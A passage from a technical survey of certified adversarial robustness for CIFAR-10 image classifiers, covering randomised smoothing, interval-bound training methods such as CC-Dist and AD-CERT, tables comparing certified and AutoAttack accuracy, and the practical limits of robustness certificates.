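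where α between 0 and 1 sets the balance. The mixture is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because they come from the verifier after training.

Two methods from 2026 use a PGD-trained teacher network to guide the student network that will be certified. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to reproduce the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities on attacked images and adds an IBP loss.

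### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on the layers. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the true probability of that answer under noise is at least p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the new classifier's prediction. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

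The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the correct side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves it that far reduces the vote to 50–50. The theorem behind the formula shows that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a shorter move.

This guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ perturbations. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√3072, or about 55.4ε. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to ε = 0.0116, about 3/255.

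The true probability is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the class and another 10,000 to estimate its probability, and allows a 0.1% chance of error. If the class wins 9,100 of the 10,000 votes, the lower limit is about 0.90. When the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains.

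The sample size also caps the radius. Even 10,000 unanimous votes give a lower limit of only 0.9993. For σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.60, or 7.4/255 in ℓ∞. Certifying 8/255 at this noise level would take about 27,000 unanimous votes. More noise would raise the cap, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares recent results for ℓ∞ perturbations. The rows for PGD training show De Palma's teachers, which have the same architecture as the CC-Dist networks. SortNet is an older method with a specialised architecture.

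| Limit | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD training | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% (500 images) |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | not reported | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | SortNet | 67.72% | not reported | 56.94% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | PGD training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% (500 images) |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | not reported | 35.28% |
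| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | not reported | 40.39% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The true robust accuracy of the AD-CERT network at 8/255 is between 35.84% and 36.69%, a range of less than one point. For the PGD-trained network, it is known only to within a range of about 42 points. But certified training narrows the range partly by lowering its upper end. The CC-Dist network scores about 5 points lower than its teacher under AutoAttack and 23 points lower on clean images.

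CC-Dist loses much less accuracy at 2/255, giving up 6.7 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points under AutoAttack. The field has also made more progress at this limit. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is nine points higher than plain IBP's at 2/255, but only half a point higher at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues likewise conclude that progress at larger limits has stalled, and that older methods remain competitive there when properly tuned.

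SortNet is the exception at 8/255. Its design guarantees that changing every pixel by at most ε changes each logit by at most ε, so the gap between two logits can shrink by at most 2ε. At 8/255, if the top logit leads by more than 0.063, the prediction provably cannot change. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size. At 2/255, though, SortNet is far behind the newer ReLU methods.

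The small differences between the newest methods mean little. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own software with their own teacher, it reached 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's figure and a gap ten times AD-CERT's lead over De Palma's version. Kaulen and colleagues raised both the clean and the certified accuracy of SABR, an earlier method, by more than a point at 2/255 just by tuning it more systematically.

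Researchers also commonly tune on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every method's results got worse. Tuning on the test set doesn't invalidate any individual certificate, but it leads researchers to overestimate the share of new images they can certify.

The best empirical robustness is much higher, with the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reaching 74.97% at 8/255. Its architecture and synthetic training images explain part of its lead over the networks in the table, so the comparison with De Palma's teachers is the fairest measure of what is given up for certification.

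### Certified training as an empirical defence

Certified training might still produce good empirical robustness if it is tuned for that purpose. De Palma and colleagues noticed that training with more attack steps also reduced the IBP loss, although PGD training does not target it. They tested whether reducing that loss directly would help networks withstand AutoAttack.

One-step attacks take little compute, but training with them can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model's robustness to multi-step attacks collapses. Mądry and colleagues saw this after FGSM training. N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise to FGSM, prevents it when the perturbation limit is small, but not always when the limit is large.

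De Palma and colleagues added two penalties to N-FGSM training. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss, L_attack^(1−α) · L_IBP^α. ForwAbs penalises a rough estimate of the width of the output intervals, which takes only one extra pass through the network. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a seven-layer network after 160 epochs, averaged over five runs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are PGD training with 5 and 10 attack steps.

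| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| IBP, no attack | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

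Both penalties prevented the collapse. On CIFAR-10, plain IBP beat PGD-10 at the two larger limits, 16/255 and 24/255, though the difference at 16/255 is within the uncertainty of the runs. The difference at 24/255 is clearer, and IBP bounds certify 16.56% of images at that limit, which is close to the accuracy under AutoAttack.

A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 at any limit, so 16.73% is a low score. At the standard limit of 8/255, PGD-10 was still the best method, and IBP was almost 11 points behind. PGD training also performed best on CIFAR-100, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes.

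Network depth also matters. With PreActResNet-18 and a short training schedule, the penalties beat PGD-5 on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 and took less time. But they did badly at 12/255, where De Palma and colleagues hadn't tuned them separately. In one SVHN experiment, adding the MTL-IBP loss caused catastrophic overfitting that N-FGSM alone had avoided. Certified training is therefore a useful way to stabilise attacks that need little compute at large perturbation limits, but it doesn't replace PGD training at 8/255.

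### Limits of certificates

A certificate covers only the perturbations in its threat model. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 gives no protection against a small rotation or lighting change that changes any pixel value by more than that. It covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to length 8/255, one sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that natural changes in the data needn't fit the threat model a guarantee assumes. Empirical scores have the same weakness, since AutoAttack also searches only within the threat model.

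A certificate also applies to a single image. A certified accuracy of 65% on the test set only estimates the certified accuracy on new images, and the estimate can be poor if the sample is small or unrepresentative. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's CC-Dist network had 5.6% certified accuracy on the first 500 images and 13.96% on the whole test set.

Users can run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. This is practical for SortNet, which needs one pass through the network, and for IBP, which needs about two. Smoothing with the sample sizes above needs 10,100 passes, and branch-and-bound can take minutes. If the new image's true label is unknown, the certificate proves only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

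Smoothing adds a small chance of error. At 0.1% per image, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. More samples can reduce this risk as far as the user likes, but this takes more computation. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who deploys the original network without the noise and the vote loses it.

Even deterministic proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies this problem for certificates that, like SortNet's, rely on a limit to how fast the outputs can change. Rounding is unlikely to matter when the proven lead is 0.05, but it could when the lead is 10⁻⁹. A verifier can account for this by requiring the lead to exceed the possible rounding error.

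Finally, a low certified accuracy may result from a weak verifier rather than a weak network. In the two-pixel example, IBP failed to certify an image that the linear bound certified. Choosing a network that suits the verifier helps, but it restricts what people can build. De Palma certified a PreActResNet-18 at 2/255 after training it for that purpose with CC-Dist. Its certified accuracy was 53.63%, 11 points below the seven-layer network's, partly because the branch-and-bound software didn't support this architecture and De Palma had to rely on CROWN alone.

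### When an empirical score is more useful

Certified accuracy can't be used to rank networks that a verifier can't certify. Judging by De Palma's teacher networks, networks trained with PGD, AWP or DAC would all have certified accuracies close to zero at 8/255, while AutoAttack can detect differences of one or two percentage points between them. An empirical score is therefore the only practical measure for comparing optimisers, including extra-gradient methods, as long as the attacks are strong and at least some don't depend on gradients.

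An empirical score can also be the better guide to which network is actually more robust. The AD-CERT network has at least 35.84% true robust accuracy at 8/255, while Wu and colleagues' transformer has no such guarantee. But better attacks would have to succeed on more than half of the images that survived AutoAttack to bring the transformer's accuracy below 35.84%. The adapted attacks on the MeanSparse and neural ODE models brought accuracy only 2 to 7 points below their AutoAttack scores. Someone who wants the most correct answers under attack could reasonably choose the transformer, which is also 42 points more accurate on clean images.

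A proof for the particular image matters more than high average accuracy when a single undetected failure would be very harmful and the attacker has time to invent a new method. This holds only if the perturbations the proof allows match what the attacker can do.
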